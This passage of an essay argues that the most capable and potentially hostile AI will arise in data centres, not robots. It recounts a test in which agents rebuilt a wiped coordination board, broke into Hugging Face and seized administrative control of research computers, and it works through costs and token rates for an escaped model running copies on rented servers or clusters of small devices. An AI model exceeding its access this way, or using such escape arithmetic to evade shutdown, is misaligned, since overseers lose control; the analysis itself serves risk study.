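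But someone first has to notice the problem. The first message on the agents' board dates from 12 May, and an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board later that month. The managers who dealt with later problems didn't know how much this mattered. A repair in early July happened to wipe the board, and agents had rebuilt it by 8 July. OpenAI began to stop the test on 19 July, 68 days after the first message. That same day, agents gained full administrative control of a group of computers in the company's research division.

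That could have gone worse. An AI that controls the machines it runs on might block the people trying to stop it, or hide what it is doing until they can no longer stop it. The July agents used their access to pursue their test, so this remains a worry about more capable systems.

OpenAI has since tightened its rules. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitors knowing what the agents had done, and the monitors might miss a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.

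Stopping is also expensive. OpenAI says that the new security work came at significant cost and delayed its research. A company in a close race might hesitate to shut down its best system over an alert that could be false, but switching off one robot would be much easier.

### Copies on other machines

Shutting down one site may not be enough if the AI is already running elsewhere. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might keep operating outside their developers' computers, in persistent networks that are hard to contain.

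The hardware requirements make the simplest version of this less plausible. A full copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 needs at least one server with eight top-end chips. AMD is among the suppliers of suitable chips, but the servers are expensive and belong to companies that monitor how customers use them. Hyperstack put the price of running Kimi K3 at $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year for a single copy. An escaped AI would have to keep earning or stealing that much for each copy without attracting attention.

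It might instead spread one copy over many weaker machines. Thirteen Jetson T5000s would have just enough memory between them to hold Kimi K3's files. The model has to read about 52 GB of parameters for each token, and each machine can read 273 GB a second from its memory. If the machines took turns, each handling its own part of the model, the limit would be:

273 GB per second ÷ 52 GB per token ≈ 5 tokens per second

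Connection delays would reduce this further. For comparison, vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports 118 tokens a second for one user on 16 data-centre chips, and 370 with a method that predicts several tokens ahead. So a group of robots could in principle share one large model, but it would run at less than a twentieth of the speed it reaches in a data centre.

A smaller model would run on a single robot or a good home computer and be much harder to track down, but it would also be less capable. An escaped AI would face a trade-off between ability and concealment, which gets easier every year as software improves. For now, the trade-off favours the defenders, at least against copies of the strongest models.

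### Does intelligence need a body?

Some researchers think general intelligence depends on having a body, a view François Chollet argued for in 2017. If they are right, AI in data centres will stay limited in important ways, and the first AI with general intelligence might come from a robotics laboratory.

That would weaken the argument for data centres less than it might seem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had never had bodies, but they were good enough with software to break into another company, whatever they lacked in general intelligence. An AI without physical skills could still do great harm through computers.

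Robots and data centres can also work together. NVIDIA's robotics platform combines models for robots with artificial training data and a simulator, so a robot's model can learn a good deal before it moves a real arm. A company could also train one central model on the experience of thousands of robots, far more than any single robot could gather, and give each robot a copy.

The brain-like AI that Steven Byrnes expects would undermine the argument more. If it needed only about one gaming graphics card, a robot could carry the whole system, and comparing memory and power would no longer help us judge where a hostile AI would arise. The inventors would still probably try it on an ordinary computer first, because software is easier to test without a robot body.

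### How firm is the case?

The most capable AI will very likely appear in a data centre first. The published hardware figures are the strongest evidence for this, and the needs of AI research also support it. The July incident is direct evidence that agents there can act against people's interests without malice, and that the company running them may take weeks to understand what is happening. However, it is only one incident, and it happened in a test that invited hacking.

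The larger claims are inferences, since no AI has used markets and hired help to gain power over people, kept itself running for years against their wishes, or turned a fleet of robots on them. Control of a fleet is easier to believe than lasting independence, because it would require only access to a system that already commands the fleet, while lasting independence would require most of an industrial economy.

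A capable AI is likely to arise in a data centre because that is where it can run. This argument is not a reason to trust robots, because it becomes weaker as models shrink and as companies connect more machines to those models.
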